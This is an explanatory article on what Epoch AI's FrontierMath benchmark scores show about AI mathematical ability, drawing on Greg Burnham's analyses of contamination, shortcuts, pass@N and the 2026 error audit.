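# Greg Burnham on what FrontierMath scores show about AI's mathematical ability

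## The benchmark and Burnham's questions about it

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred original mathematics problems that professional mathematicians wrote for the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch gives the problems to AI models, and a program checks the final answers. A model's score is the percentage it gets right. When Epoch launched the benchmark in November 2024, none of the six leading models it tested solved more than 2% of the problems. By September 2026, an OpenAI model had reached 100% on the hardest tier, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a tracker of Epoch's data. Judging a model's mathematical ability from these scores is harder than it may seem.

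Greg Burnham leads Epoch's benchmarking team, according to the notes for Epoch AI's May 2026 podcast episode *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* His analyses from 2025 and 2026 focus on four questions. Which skills does a FrontierMath score reflect? How often do models reach the right answer without the reasoning that the problem's author intended? How much of the benchmark could existing models solve, given enough attempts? When a score rises, has the model learned to solve new kinds of problems, or does it only solve more reliably the problems it could already solve sometimes?

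Burnham wrote only some of what Epoch publishes about the benchmark. Epoch AI's *AI in math*, an index of the institute's work on the subject, lists him as the sole author of two pieces from October 2025 that contain most of his argument. One is Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, a report on a Google model. Google commissioned it, Epoch kept editorial control, and Burnham wrote it in the institute's voice, as "we". The other is Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), a newsletter essay in which he describes his own experiments and openly makes some guesses. He published another signed essay in May 2026, on what should replace the older reasoning benchmarks. In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the institute told readers that Gradient Updates, its series of more opinionated pieces, gives its writers' views and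 not necessarily its own, and Burnham's signed essays should be read the same way. Epoch's short posts announcing new records carry no individual byline, so their claims are the institute's.

### How the benchmark works

More than 60 mathematicians contributed to the original set, including professors, Fields medalists and International Mathematical Olympiad question writers. According to *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), each problem had to be new and unpublished, with a definite answer that a computer could verify. Other experts then checked each problem for correctness and ambiguity and rated its difficulty. A second review of a random subsample found errors in about 1 problem in 20, far below the 42% that Epoch's audit found in June 2026.

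Epoch sorts the problems into four tiers. Tiers 1–3 run from advanced undergraduate exercises to early research, and Tier 4 consists of exceptionally hard research-level problems. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days or, by one of Epoch's estimates for Tier 4, weeks. The first version of the benchmark, v1, had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 50 in Tier 4. The corrected version, v2, released on 12 June 2026, has 295 and 43. Epoch has published twelve of the problems, ten from Tiers 1–3 and two from Tier 4, and it normally reports scores on the ones it keeps private. Version 1 has 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and 48 in Tier 4, and most of the scores Burnham discusses are out of those totals.

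Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the full test procedure. The model receives the problem and the type of answer required, such as a Python integer. It can reason at length and run Python code, with 30 seconds for each run and no memory carried over between runs. It has a limit of 1,000,000 tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. If it reaches 660,000, its next message must submit an answer. The submission is a small Python function called answer(), which returns a number or some other mathematical object. A script runs the function and compares the result with the known solution. The model earns one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong or missing one. The prompt tells the model to explain its reasoning before submitting, but the explanation doesn't affect the score.

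A score therefore depends on the scaffold (the prompt, the tools and the token limit) as well as on the model. Until November 2025 the token limit was a tenth of its present size. Burnham notes in his Epoch AI essay that GPT-5 scored 25% under the old limit, which it overran on 3% of problems, and 29% in a run with ten times that limit. Several of the most expensive models had no programming interface when they came out, so Epoch's staff pasted the problems by hand into a chat app, where the models could also search the web. Epoch considers the searching fair because the problems are private and looking up papers is a normal part of mathematics. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* warns that OpenAI may have used a stronger scaffold or more computing time for its own early results, and that it tested on a different subset of 180 problems.

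One of the easier public samples, in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems*, shows what the short-form answers look like. The task is to count the nonzero solutions of

x³y + y³z + z³x = 0

where x, y and z come from the finite field with 5¹⁸ elements, and where solutions that are multiples of one another count once. The field has about 3.8 trillion elements, so trying every combination is hopeless. The published solution starts with small cases that a computer can handle. Over the fields with 5, 25 and 125 elements there are 6, 26 and 126 solutions. The Weil conjectures, which despite their name are theorems, give a formula for the count over the field with 5ⁿ elements:

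5ⁿ + 1 − (α₁ⁿ + α₂ⁿ + … + α₆ⁿ)

The six α's are complex numbers of absolute value √5, and the three small counts are enough to determine them. For n = 18 each of the six powers equals −5⁹, so the answer is 5¹⁸ + 6·5⁹ + 1, or 3,814,708,984,376. A solver who merely continued the pattern 6, 26, 126 would write 5¹⁸ + 1 and miss by more than 11 million. (Three readers found errors in the code and solution that Epoch had first posted for this problem.)

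Besiroglu and colleagues required problems to be "guessproof", with less than a 1% chance of a correct guess without the mathematical work. Most answers are large integers or complicated symbolic expressions, for which the chance is far smaller. Blind guessing therefore scores about 0% on FrontierMath, compared with 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options. Some answers are easier to guess than others. The answer to another public sample is 9811, a prime that leaves remainder 4 on division by 7, and there are only about 200 such primes below 10,000. Someone who somehow knew that the answer was below 10,000 would have about one chance in 200 of guessing it. That chance is negligible on one attempt, but 32 independent guesses would succeed about 15% of the time.

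Ruling out luck does not show how a model got its answer. In the counting problem, a model could reach the same integer and earn the same point by proving that the six α's are the only ones that fit, by finding six numbers that match the small cases without checking whether others also do, or by recalling the formula from the literature, where this curve is well known.

### One attempt or many

The usual headline figure is the single-run score, the share of problems a model answers correctly with one attempt at each. Burnham also uses pass@N, the share it solves at least once in N attempts. Suppose a model attempts each of ten problems three times. It solves problems 1, 2 and 3 in the first run, 1, 2 and 4 in the second, and 1, 3 and 5 in the third. Its single-run score is 30% each time, but its pass@3 is 50% because it solved five different problems at least once, though only problem 1 in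 every run.

Two runs of a model can get the same score while solving somewhat different problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of GPT-5 Pro, one by hand in the web app and one on the standard scaffold. Each solved six of the 48 problems, or 13%, with only four problems in common. Together they solved eight, for a pass@2 of 17%.

The gap between the two measures comes from problems that a model solves only some of the time. If its chance of success on one attempt is p, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is 10%, the chance over 32 attempts is 97%, so the problem adds, on average, a tenth of a point to a single run and almost a whole point to pass@32. Burnham says that anyone who wants to use a model on problems like these should consider the single-run score. Pass@N needs an answer key to identify a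 correct attempt, and a mathematician working on an unsolved question doesn't have one. Pass@N is useful for measuring what a model can do at all, but only because the guessing rate is near zero. With a higher rate, repeated attempts would count more lucky guesses as successes.

### OpenAI's access to the problems

OpenAI, whose models are among those Epoch tests, paid for the benchmark. It commissioned and owns the 300 problems of Tiers 1–3, and later commissioned the harder expansion. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch may test any model and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI as the sponsor, which it received after the launch and before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Many of the contributing mathematicians had not known that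 an AI company was funding the project, and Epoch conceded that it should have been more open with them.

The obvious worry is that OpenAI could train its models on the answers. In a reply under the LessWrong forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not do this. Outsiders cannot check that agreement, but they can look at the held-out set, the problems whose solutions Epoch has kept back. OpenAI has the statements of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 of v1 and the solutions to 237 of them. Of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, it has the statements and solutions for 28 and neither for the other 20.

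If access inflated scores, OpenAI's models should do better on the problems whose solutions the company has than on the others. In March 2026, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* made this comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro.

| Private problems in v1 | Score where OpenAI has the solutions | Score on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

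The two gaps point in opposite directions, and Epoch reports that neither is statistically significant. But Tiers 1–3 have only 53 held-out problems, so a rough 95% interval for the true gap there runs from about 4 points in favour of the held-out problems to about 25 points in favour of the others. The model is unlikely to be mostly reciting solutions it has seen, because it would then score far below 42% on the held-out problems. However, the data are still consistent with an advantage of 10 or 15 points on the problems that were not held out.

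In Tier 4 the percentages correspond to 7 problems out of 28 and 11 out of 20, so a single held-out problem moves the held-out score by 5 points. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.07 on those counts. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in fifteen. Earlier models also did better on the held-out problems. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 and 10 of the 20, and five of the eight problems that GPT-5 Pro solved in its two runs were held out. These results are evidence against a large benefit from access, but they do not independently confirm one another, because they all come from the same 48 problems. The 20 held-out problems may just be easier. Running other developers' models on the same split would help settle that, because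 those companies have seen neither set.

In a footnote to Epoch AI's October 2025 report, Burnham says that OpenAI's models had shown no significant difference in scores between held-out and other problems up to then. In Tiers 1–3, this comparison would miss one kind of advantage. OpenAI has the statements of the held-out problems, so if it had used them to decide which mathematics to train on, its scores would rise on both sets of problems and the gap would not change. Nothing in Epoch's figures suggests that OpenAI did this. Tier 4 is a better test because Epoch also withholds the problem statements, but it uses only 20 held-out problems.

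## Knowledge, calculation, creativity and shortcuts

In October 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set what were then record scores on FrontierMath: 29% on Tiers 1–3 and 10% on Tier 4. In his report on the model for Epoch AI, Burnham put the gains down to better knowledge of the relevant mathematics and a better ability to use it in long, exact calculations. He thought it less clear that a FrontierMath score measures creativity, although Epoch had designed the benchmark to test it. (The model results in this section date from 2025 unless the text gives a later date, and newer models score far higher.)

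His reason is that a mathematician who has read about a technique only has to remember it and see that it applies, rather than invent it. The techniques that FrontierMath problems need often appear in the mathematical literature, sometimes without the problem's author knowing. One contributor believed that nobody had written down the formula behind his problem, but an AI model found it in slides he had made and forgotten.

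FrontierMath was designed to test more than knowledge. Evan Chen, who coaches the US olympiad team, compared it with olympiads in a November 2024 blog post, *FrontierMath*. Olympiad setters want problems that require creative insight, little calculation and no specialised knowledge. By Chen's account, FrontierMath also demands insight but reverses the other two criteria. Problem writers could require heavy computation and obscure theory, since an AI system can run code and has already read a great deal. Chen also recalled that the organisers were "pretty ruthless" about rejecting problems whose answers a solver could guess from a pattern.

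If every problem needed knowledge, calculation and creativity, a model without creativity would fail however much it knew. So Deep Think, which scored 29%, either had some creativity or could solve many of the problems without any. Burnham leaned towards the second explanation, partly because of ratings Epoch had collected from the problems' authors.

### The authors' ratings

When Epoch built Tiers 1–3, it asked the problem writers to rate each problem from 1 to 5 for how much background knowledge, precision and creativity it required. Burnham compared these ratings with Deep Think's results.

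| Rating | Correlation with Deep Think's success | p-value | Equivalent solve rates, low-rated and high-rated problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | −0.22 | below 0.00001 | 39% and 19% |
| Precision | −0.24 | below 0.00001 | 40% and 18% |
| Creativity | −0.09 | 0.07 | 33% and 25% |

The last column illustrates what each correlation would mean if the authors had rated every problem "low" or "high", with half the problems in each group. Deep Think did worse on problems rated higher on any measure, but the creativity rating correlated least with its results. Burnham found the same pattern for most of the models Epoch had tested.

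He acknowledged that even the two larger correlations are "not particularly high". Epoch doesn't name the coefficient it used, so it would be a mistake to square these numbers to get a "share of variance explained", a step that is valid for Pearson's coefficient. The p-values fit Pearson's coefficient badly, because even with all 338 private problems, a Pearson correlation of −0.22 would have a p-value of about 0.00005, several times the reported upper limit. Kendall's rank correlation, which compares problems in pairs, would fit better.

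The contrast between creativity and the other two ratings is also less firm than the p-values make it look. With 290 problems, each correlation has a sampling error of roughly 0.06, so the true correlation for creativity could be from about −0.2 to just above zero. Burnham reports no test of whether the creativity correlation differs from those for background and precision.

If the creativity correlation really is close to zero, one explanation is that the ratings are poor. Each author judged their own problem without a common standard, so one author's 4 for creativity may be another's 2. That inconsistency would hide a real relationship, and creativity is probably harder to rate than background knowledge. Burnham's explanation is that the authors rated how much a human would have to invent, while the model substituted knowledge because it already knew the trick. The correlation would also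 be near zero if the model had plenty of creativity, because the more creative problems would give it no extra trouble. The ratings aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Errors in the benchmark may also have distorted Burnham's correlations, which he computed on v1, before Epoch's corrections of June 2026. When the answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit. Random errors would weaken all three correlations. But problem writers probably make more mistakes in long calculations, and if so, the errors would exaggerate the link between precision and failure. Repeating the analysis on v2 would show how much the errors changed the results.

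### Three ways to solve one problem

The better evidence for Burnham's view comes from how models reach their answers. Most FrontierMath problems are private, but Deep Think was among the first models to solve a variant of one of the public samples. The variant, which arose from a mistake in the original submission, is easier than the problems Epoch aims for, even in the lower tiers. It describes a procedure for rearranging a list of numbers, and the solver has to recognise this procedure as the stack-sorting map, which mathematicians have studied for decades.

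Given the list 3, 1, 4, 2, the procedure reads from left to right and puts each number on top of a stack. Before adding a number, it takes any smaller numbers off the top and writes them down. So it stacks 3, then 1. Before adding 4, it takes off 1, then 3. It then stacks 4 and 2, and at the end it takes off 2, then 4. The output is 1, 3, 2, 4, which is closer to sorted but still has one descent, a place where the next number is smaller.

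The solution depends on counting descents. Defant (2020), in *Troupes, Cumulants, and Stack-Sorting*, found an exact formula for their average number. If A(m) is the average number of descents left after the procedure has run on m numbers in random order, then

A(m) + 1 = (m + 1) × (3 − 1/0! − 1/1! − 1/2! − … − 1/(m + 1)!)

For four numbers this gives A(4) = 5/12, or 10 descents in total across the 24 possible lists. A solver who remembers the formula needs only a short calculation to finish the problem.

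A solver who doesn't remember it could try to prove it, which is hard. Defant represents the lists as trees and counts the trees with tools from free probability, a theory of random quantities for which the order of multiplication matters. He remarks that it is "not at all clear" how standard methods could show even that the average, divided by the length of the list, settles down to a limit. (It does, at 3 − e, or about 0.28.)

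There is also a way to find the formula without proving it. A short program can run the procedure on every list of up to five numbers. The average numbers of descents are 0, 0, 1/6, 5/12 and 83/120, which look like nothing in particular. But add 1 to each and divide by m + 1, and they become

1/2, 1/3, 7/24, 17/60, 203/720

The drops from each fraction to the next are 1/6, 1/24, 1/120 and 1/720. These are 1/3!, 1/4!, 1/5! and 1/6!, so the next drop is presumably 1/7!, and the formula follows.

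Deep Think sometimes recalled the formula. In Burnham's example, it gave the correct formula but cited a paper by a different mathematician, which doesn't contain it. When asked, it named the correct paper but gave the wrong journal and two dead links. At other times it tried to derive the formula from scratch, and succeeded only when it calculated small cases and extrapolated. GPT-5 Pro and Grok 4 Heavy also solved the problem, though no model did so every time.

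Extrapolating like this is guessing, but the guess has evidence behind it. Four drops that match four consecutive factorials are unlikely to be a coincidence, and a careful solver could test the pattern on lists of six. Even so, the match doesn't prove that the pattern holds for longer lists. In the counting problem from the previous section, an equally neat pattern leads to the wrong answer. Burnham says that Epoch designs real FrontierMath problems to resist this strategy, but that models can be very good at it. He doesn't estimate how often it works on the private problems.

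### Shortcuts in the literature

Blind guessing almost never works on FrontierMath, and extrapolation works only when the small cases happen to reveal the general pattern. Finding the right theorem in a paper is more reliable than either. If the theorem is true and the model applies it correctly, the answer is fully justified, even if the model did little of the work the problem's author had in mind.

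This seems to have happened in March 2026, when GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before. According to Epoch AI's preliminary analysis, it found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. The rules allowed this, and finding the preprint was useful, since a mathematician with the same question would have been glad to see it. But the author's estimate of the problem's difficulty no longer applied. The solution is evidence that GPT-5.4 Pro could search the literature and use what it found, and only weak evidence that it could have solved the problem without the preprint.

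Sometimes a model does follow the intended argument. The mathematician Jonathan Novak wrote one of the five Tier 4 problems that Deep Think solved, and he said that its approach was "identical to what I had in mind", which rules out a lucky guess or a shortcut. However, he also described the problem as one of a large class of limits in random matrix theory that can be solved with essentially the same argument, so Deep Think's solution was a skilled use of a known method.

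Dan Romik, one of two mathematicians whom Epoch hired to try Deep Think, gave it two new problems in the style of Tier 4. Deep Think solved the first by recognising which known techniques applied and using them heuristically. It failed the second, which Romik thought required more original thinking. These results fit Burnham's thesis, but o3-mini, an older model, had solved the second problem, to Romik's amazement. Either o3-mini showed originality that a stronger model lacked, or the problem needed less originality than Romik believed.

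Other mathematicians had a similar impression of the models. In a January 2026 podcast for Epoch AI, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto told Burnham that a model asked to prove something in algebraic geometry mostly looks for the result, or a close relative, in the literature and adds a step or two. He said this was "just based on vibes". He also thought that models had not yet solved problems that require creativity. That view soon became harder to defend. By July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, AI systems had made significant autonomous contributions to research mathematics.

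People can disagree about where knowledge ends and creativity begins. According to *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, choosing the right direction and recognising an unexpected connection between subjects are themselves forms of creativity. By that standard, a model that finds how an obscure theorem applies to an unfamiliar problem has been slightly creative, and Burnham's contrast becomes one of degree. His narrower observation that Deep Think's strength was finding and applying existing ideas would still hold.

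### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Burnham also tested Deep Think on a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) that requires almost no background knowledge. Turbo the snail wants to cross a board with 2024 rows and 2023 columns, from the top row to the bottom. Every row except the first and last contains one hidden monster, and no column contains more than one. When Turbo meets a monster, he goes back to the top, but he remembers where it was. The task is to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees he gets across.

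Going straight down one column after another could take 2023 attempts. The answer is 3. On his first attempt, Turbo walks along the second row until he meets its monster. The rest of that column must be safe, so he only has to get underneath the monster. He can go around it on the left or on the right, and the third row has only one monster, which can't block both sides. One of his next two attempts must therefore succeed. (If the first monster is at the edge of the board, he can't go around both sides. He then moves down the board in a staircase, which either gets him across or reveals a safe way back to the monster's column.)

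Deep Think gave the correct answer, 3, in four of its ten attempts, but its reasoning was wrong each time. It told Turbo to go down two adjacent columns, then claimed that Turbo's third attempt must succeed without saying what that attempt would be. The plan fails if the two monsters are diagonally adjacent, because Turbo can't pass between them. In another four attempts, Deep Think answered 2022. Grok 4 had failed the same problem in all ten of its attempts earlier in the year, sometimes giving the right number with the same faulty strategy.

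A program that checks only the final answer would give Deep Think 40% on this problem. IMO graders give at most one point out of seven for a correct answer without a proof. The example shows that the two kinds of marking can give different scores, but it isn't a good guide to how often they do on FrontierMath. The answer, 3, is far easier to guess than a typical FrontierMath answer, and the problem was public before Deep Think's training data ended, so the model may have remembered it.

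Reading the reasoning can also reveal progress that checking only the answer would miss. On a harder problem from the same olympiad, about the values that a certain kind of function can take, Deep Think gave the wrong answer in nine of ten attempts. In the tenth, it found the example needed for the right answer but couldn't prove that no other function was more extreme, and relied on a result it had made up. Some of the failed attempts also contained correct proofs of simpler facts.

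This is why Burnham uses olympiad problems alongside FrontierMath. They are meant to need no advanced knowledge, so the hard ones must be difficult for some other reason, often an unfamiliar set-up. People grade the proofs, so a model can't get full marks for an answer it hasn't justified. But there are only six IMO problems a year, grading is slow, and once the problems are public, a correct solution may be recited from memory. Burnham therefore treated Deep Think's failures on the 2024 problems as informative and would have given much less weight to a success.

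### Grinding and the 2025 olympiad

Even a correct proof can involve very little creativity. In Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*, which xAI commissioned, Burnham described how language models "grind out" solutions. One contest problem starts with the parabola y = x² − 4, rotates it by 60° about the origin, and asks where the two curves meet in the lower right quadrant. Grok 4 and its rivals wrote down the equation of the rotated curve, substituted one equation into the other, and solved

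3x⁴ + 2√3x³ − 25x² − 6√3x + 40 = 0

A clever student can notice that, for this symmetrical curve, the rotation has the same effect as a reflection in the line y = −√3x. The point must lie on that line, which leaves only x² + √3x − 4 = 0 to solve. On a harder problem about random points in a hexagon, the sample solution builds up neatly from triangles and rectangles. Grok 4 instead used coordinates and a quadruple integral, and it was the first model to get the answer in MathArena's tests of AI models on recent maths contests.

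Grinding is legitimate mathematics because, unlike extrapolation, it can justify every step. Burnham's verdict was "Grinds are good, if you can get them." Grinding also suits FrontierMath, whose problems were allowed to require any amount of computation, so a rising score may mean that models can get through longer calculations with fewer mistakes. A few months later, though, Deep Think became the first model Burnham had seen take something like the shorter route on the parabola problem.

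In July 2025, before that year's IMO, Burnham described for Epoch AI what would count as something new. He wrote that the harder problems call for abstraction (deriving general truths), creativity (coming up with something new) and depth (many steps). He warned that obscure knowledge could remove the need for creativity even on these problems. Models had connected one problem from the 2025 US olympiad to Gabriel graphs, a specialised topic that the organisers probably didn't expect any contestant to know. Grok 4 Heavy later got further with the same idea, which Burnham credited more to its knowledge than to its inventiveness.

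Experimental models from Google and OpenAI then each solved five of the six IMO problems, enough for a gold medal. Burnham responded in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (Epoch AI, 2025). On Chen's difficulty scale, the five solved problems ranged from 5 to 25 and the unsolved one was a "brutal" 50. Google had already announced in May that a version of Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30. The contest therefore had no problems in the difficulty range where a new ability would have shown up. Burnham also found that the solutions to the five easier problems mostly took the obvious approach or relied on laborious algebra.

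His argument about creativity is persuasive, but he was less impressed by the result than he had expected to be. In July he gave a 5% chance that a language model would produce a creative solution or solve problem 3 or 6, which are usually the hardest. He wrote that solving either problem would be at least "a leap forward" in writing proofs. Both companies' models solved problem 3, and in August he called the progress incremental because it had turned out to be unusually easy. Chen's rating of 25 supports him. Still, Litt warned in his conversation with Burnham that judging a problem's difficulty after a model has solved it leads people to keep raising the standard.

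Burnham credited the models that won gold medals with reliability. Each model had one submission per problem and produced five proofs without a logical gap, written in ordinary mathematical prose that no program could check. A FrontierMath score can't measure that kind of reliability because it depends only on final answers.

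## How much of the benchmark was within reach

In October 2025, the best single-run score on Tiers 1–3 was 29%. A problem that run didn't solve might be beyond every existing model, or the model might solve it one time in ten and have been unlucky. To find out how many problems were in each group, Burnham counted every problem that any model had solved in any run Epoch had on record, and he published the results that month in his essay for Epoch AI. Those results, and the figures below unless noted, cover the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 of v1.

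Burnham counted even a single success because a model that solves a problem once can produce the ideas it needs, so a later model has a better chance of solving it reliably. (A shortcut can produce a success too, so one success is weaker evidence about ideas than about answers.)

He also wanted to test a finding from some experiments with language models that pass@N, the share of problems solved at least once in N attempts, grows in proportion to the logarithm of N. Each doubling of the attempts would then add the same number of percentage points, so a model that kept to this pattern would eventually solve the whole benchmark. GPT-5 gained 5.4 points when it went from one attempt to two. At that rate, it would reach 100% after about 13 doublings, or roughly 9,000 attempts at each problem.

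### Thirty-two runs of GPT-5

Burnham ran GPT-5 on the benchmark 32 times, using Epoch's scaffold with ten times the token limit then in use. He meant to use the model's "high" reasoning setting, but a bug caused the runs to use "medium". He doubted this mattered much, since the high setting had scored 27% on the standard scaffold and medium had scored 25%.

| Attempts at each problem | Problems solved at least once | pass@N | Gain from the last doubling |
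|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 29% | – |
| 2 | 101 | 35% | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 114 | 39% | 4.5 points |
| 8 | 123 | 43% | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 130 | 45% | 2.1 points |
| 32 | 134 | 46% | 1.5 points |

Each doubling of the number of attempts added about one point less than the one before. If that pattern continued, going from 32 attempts to 64 would add half a point, and further doublings would add nothing. Burnham allowed that the gains might last somewhat longer and guessed that GPT-5 would level off below 50%. He acknowledged that the data could also fit a curve that rises very slowly without ever leveling off.

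The gains shrank because of how often GPT-5 solved each problem. Going from one attempt to two helps most with problems that a model solves about half the time, while going from 16 to 32 helps most with those it solves about 4% of the time. For every doubling to add the same amount, the benchmark would need as many problems that GPT-5 solves 2–4% of the time as problems it solves 20–40% of the time, but it had far fewer of the rarely solved ones. A typical run solved 85 of the 134 problems that GPT-5 solved at least once, so the average success rate on those 134 was nearly two in three.

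### A hundred more attempts at ten problems

Burnham picked ten problems at random from those that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. All 1,000 attempts failed. He concluded that there was no "gold mine" of problems that GPT-5 could solve with 100 more attempts.

That conclusion holds for a large gold mine. There were 125 unsolved problems to draw from. If 30 of them were certain to give way within 100 more attempts, a random draw of ten would miss all 30 only about 6% of the time. If there were 15 such problems, which is 5% of the benchmark, the draw would miss them all about a quarter of the time. (These two calculations are not Burnham's.)

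The check is much weaker for problems that GPT-5 solves very rarely, as Burnham himself pointed out. He imagined a problem that takes ten steps, with a 1/2 chance of getting each step right. The chance of solving it on one attempt is

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1024

and the model would need 709 attempts for about even odds of a single success. Burnham said he would still want to call such a problem within reach. He didn't work out what his check would show if all ten problems were like this, but the calculation is short. The chance that 1,000 attempts all fail is (1023/1024)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 38%. Ten problems that Burnham would count as within reach could therefore easily have given the result he saw.

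His estimate doesn't match his definition. A problem with a success rate of 1 in 1,024 counts as within reach, but 32 runs will almost always fail to solve it. The cap he inferred is better read as a limit on what GPT-5 would solve in some practical number of attempts.

### Pooling every model

Burnham next combined the GPT-5 runs with all of Epoch's other runs and called the result pass@the-kitchen-sink. The collection contained 127 runs in six groups of very different sizes.

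| Group | Runs | Solved at least once | Problems no other group solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | 16 | 49% | 14 |
| GPT-5 | 32 | 46% | 1 |
| Various models on Epoch's benchmarking hub | 52 | 37% | 7 |
| o4-mini | 20 | 33% | 1 |
| Miscellaneous experiments | 6 | 33% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 | 29% | 2 |

Together, the models had solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. At least two groups had solved 140 of those 165. Burnham inferred that models from different developers have similar strengths, so if one can solve a problem, another probably can too. GPT-5's 32 runs solved one problem that the other groups had not.

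ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system, was the exception. OpenAI ran it 16 times and Epoch graded the answers. On a single attempt it scored 27%, slightly below GPT-5, but its pass@N rose to 34%, 40%, 45% and finally 49% at 16 attempts, compared with 45% for GPT-5. Comparing only their single-run scores would therefore have wrongly suggested that GPT-5 could solve more of the benchmark.

Burnham attributed ChatGPT Agent's 14 unique solves to its web search tool, which no other model in the pool had. He wrote that no FrontierMath problem can simply be looked up, but some require adapting an obscure result that a search can find. This fits a later case in which GPT-5.4 Pro used a forgotten preprint to solve a Tier 4 problem. His explanation is still a guess, because ChatGPT Agent also ran on OpenAI's own scaffold, and either difference could have helped. Rerunning ChatGPT Agent without the search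 tool would separate the two effects.

### From 57% to 70%

The "less than 70%" in the essay's title comes from taking the 57% already solved and adding three estimates of what further runs might achieve.

| Step | Points added | Running total | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems that some model has solved | – | 57% | A count |
| Unlimited further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent | 7 | 64% | Extrapolation from the two pass@N curves |
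| Unlimited further runs of all the other models | 6 | 70% | An assumption |

Burnham presents only the 57% as a finding and describes the rest as "guesswork". ChatGPT Agent accounts for 6 of the 7 points. Its gains per doubling were 6.9, 5.9, 4.8 and 4.0 points, and if they kept falling by about a point each time, the next three would be 3, 2 and 1. GPT-5 adds half a point, rounded up. Burnham had no comparable curve for the other models, so he assumed they had as much room left as ChatGPT Agent.

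Burnham chose assumptions that would make the total high. He assumed that the new problems from each source would not overlap, although the existing ones overlapped heavily. He was also generous to the other models, whose runs had together solved only 13 problems that neither GPT-5 nor ChatGPT Agent had.

However, the 6 points for ChatGPT Agent assume that its gains keep falling by about one point each time. Each gain was also about 83% of the one before, and four numbers are too few to tell which pattern holds. If each gain stayed at 83% of the one before, ChatGPT Agent would add another 20 points instead of 6 and level off at about 69% on its own. That would leave almost no room under Burnham's cap for problems that only the other models could solve. The same change matters less for GPT-5, whose gains were falling faster. It adds about 4 points and puts GPT-5's limit at about 50%, close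 to Burnham's own figure.

Burnham then asked how many of the remaining 30% of problems were hard and how many had errors. He reported that Epoch had estimated at the original release that 7% of problems had serious errors, and that when he wrote, it knew of uncorrected errors in 2%. To be safe, he assumed that 10% had errors. That left 20% of the benchmark probably out of reach for the models of October 2025.

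### The 2026 audit

The allowance for errors turned out to be far too small. In a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* dated 11 May 2026, Epoch AI reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were right. The final count, after a full human review, was higher. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the June update corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and removed 5. In Tier 4 it corrected 12 and removed 7. In total, 147 of the original 350 problems (42%) were corrected or removed, including 128 of the 300 (43%) in Tiers 1–3, the part Burnham studied.

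Burnham's 10% had been cautious by the standards of the time. It was twice the error rate in the second review from the benchmark's launch, which Epoch AI had called comparable to that of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. Even the new count may be too low. If a model can solve a problem, its answer will differ from a wrong answer key and reveal the error, but an AI-assisted review has much less evidence to use when no model can solve the problem.

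A faulty problem can look like a hard one in the score records. In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems. The grading program for one had been rejecting correct answers, and when Epoch regraded the old answers, GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 each gained a point. The other problem's statement was wrong, so Epoch corrected it and reran the strongest models, only two of which solved the new version. One of the public sample problems also had an error in its statement, and several models had been correctly solving the problem as written.

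Burnham's estimate that 20% of the problems were sound but too hard does not hold with the true error rate of 43%. He started with 100% and subtracted the 70% within reach and the 10% he counted as faulty. Replacing the 10% with 43% gives minus 13%. The subtraction assumes that all the faulty problems are among the 30% that models would never solve, which is impossible if 43% are faulty. Either models could earn points on many faulty problems, or the 70% was too high for v1 as it stood.

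Models had failed to solve 125 of the 290 private problems. If the faults were spread evenly between public and private problems, about 124 of the 290 were faulty. The closeness of these totals doesn't establish that the unsolved problems were the faulty ones, or that models had already solved all the others.

But the totals don't show whether the faulty problems are the unsolved ones. A model can earn a point on a faulty problem if it reads an ambiguous statement as the author intended, or makes the same mistake as the author. Because the totals are so close, there must be about as many sound problems among the 125 unsolved as faulty ones among the 165 solved. If faults had no effect on whether a model earned the point, about 70 sound problems, a quarter of the benchmark, would have remained unsolved. If no model ever earned a point on a faulty problem, the number would be close to zero.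 Burnham's 20% lies between these two figures, but his derivation gives no reason to prefer it to any other figure in the range.

The audit also weakens the ten-problem check, because giving GPT-5 another 100 attempts at a problem with a wrong answer key doesn't test its mathematical ability. If the unsolved problems had faults at the average rate, about four of the ten would have been faulty. The real number was probably higher, since faulty problems are more likely to go unsolved.

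### The same models on the corrected problems

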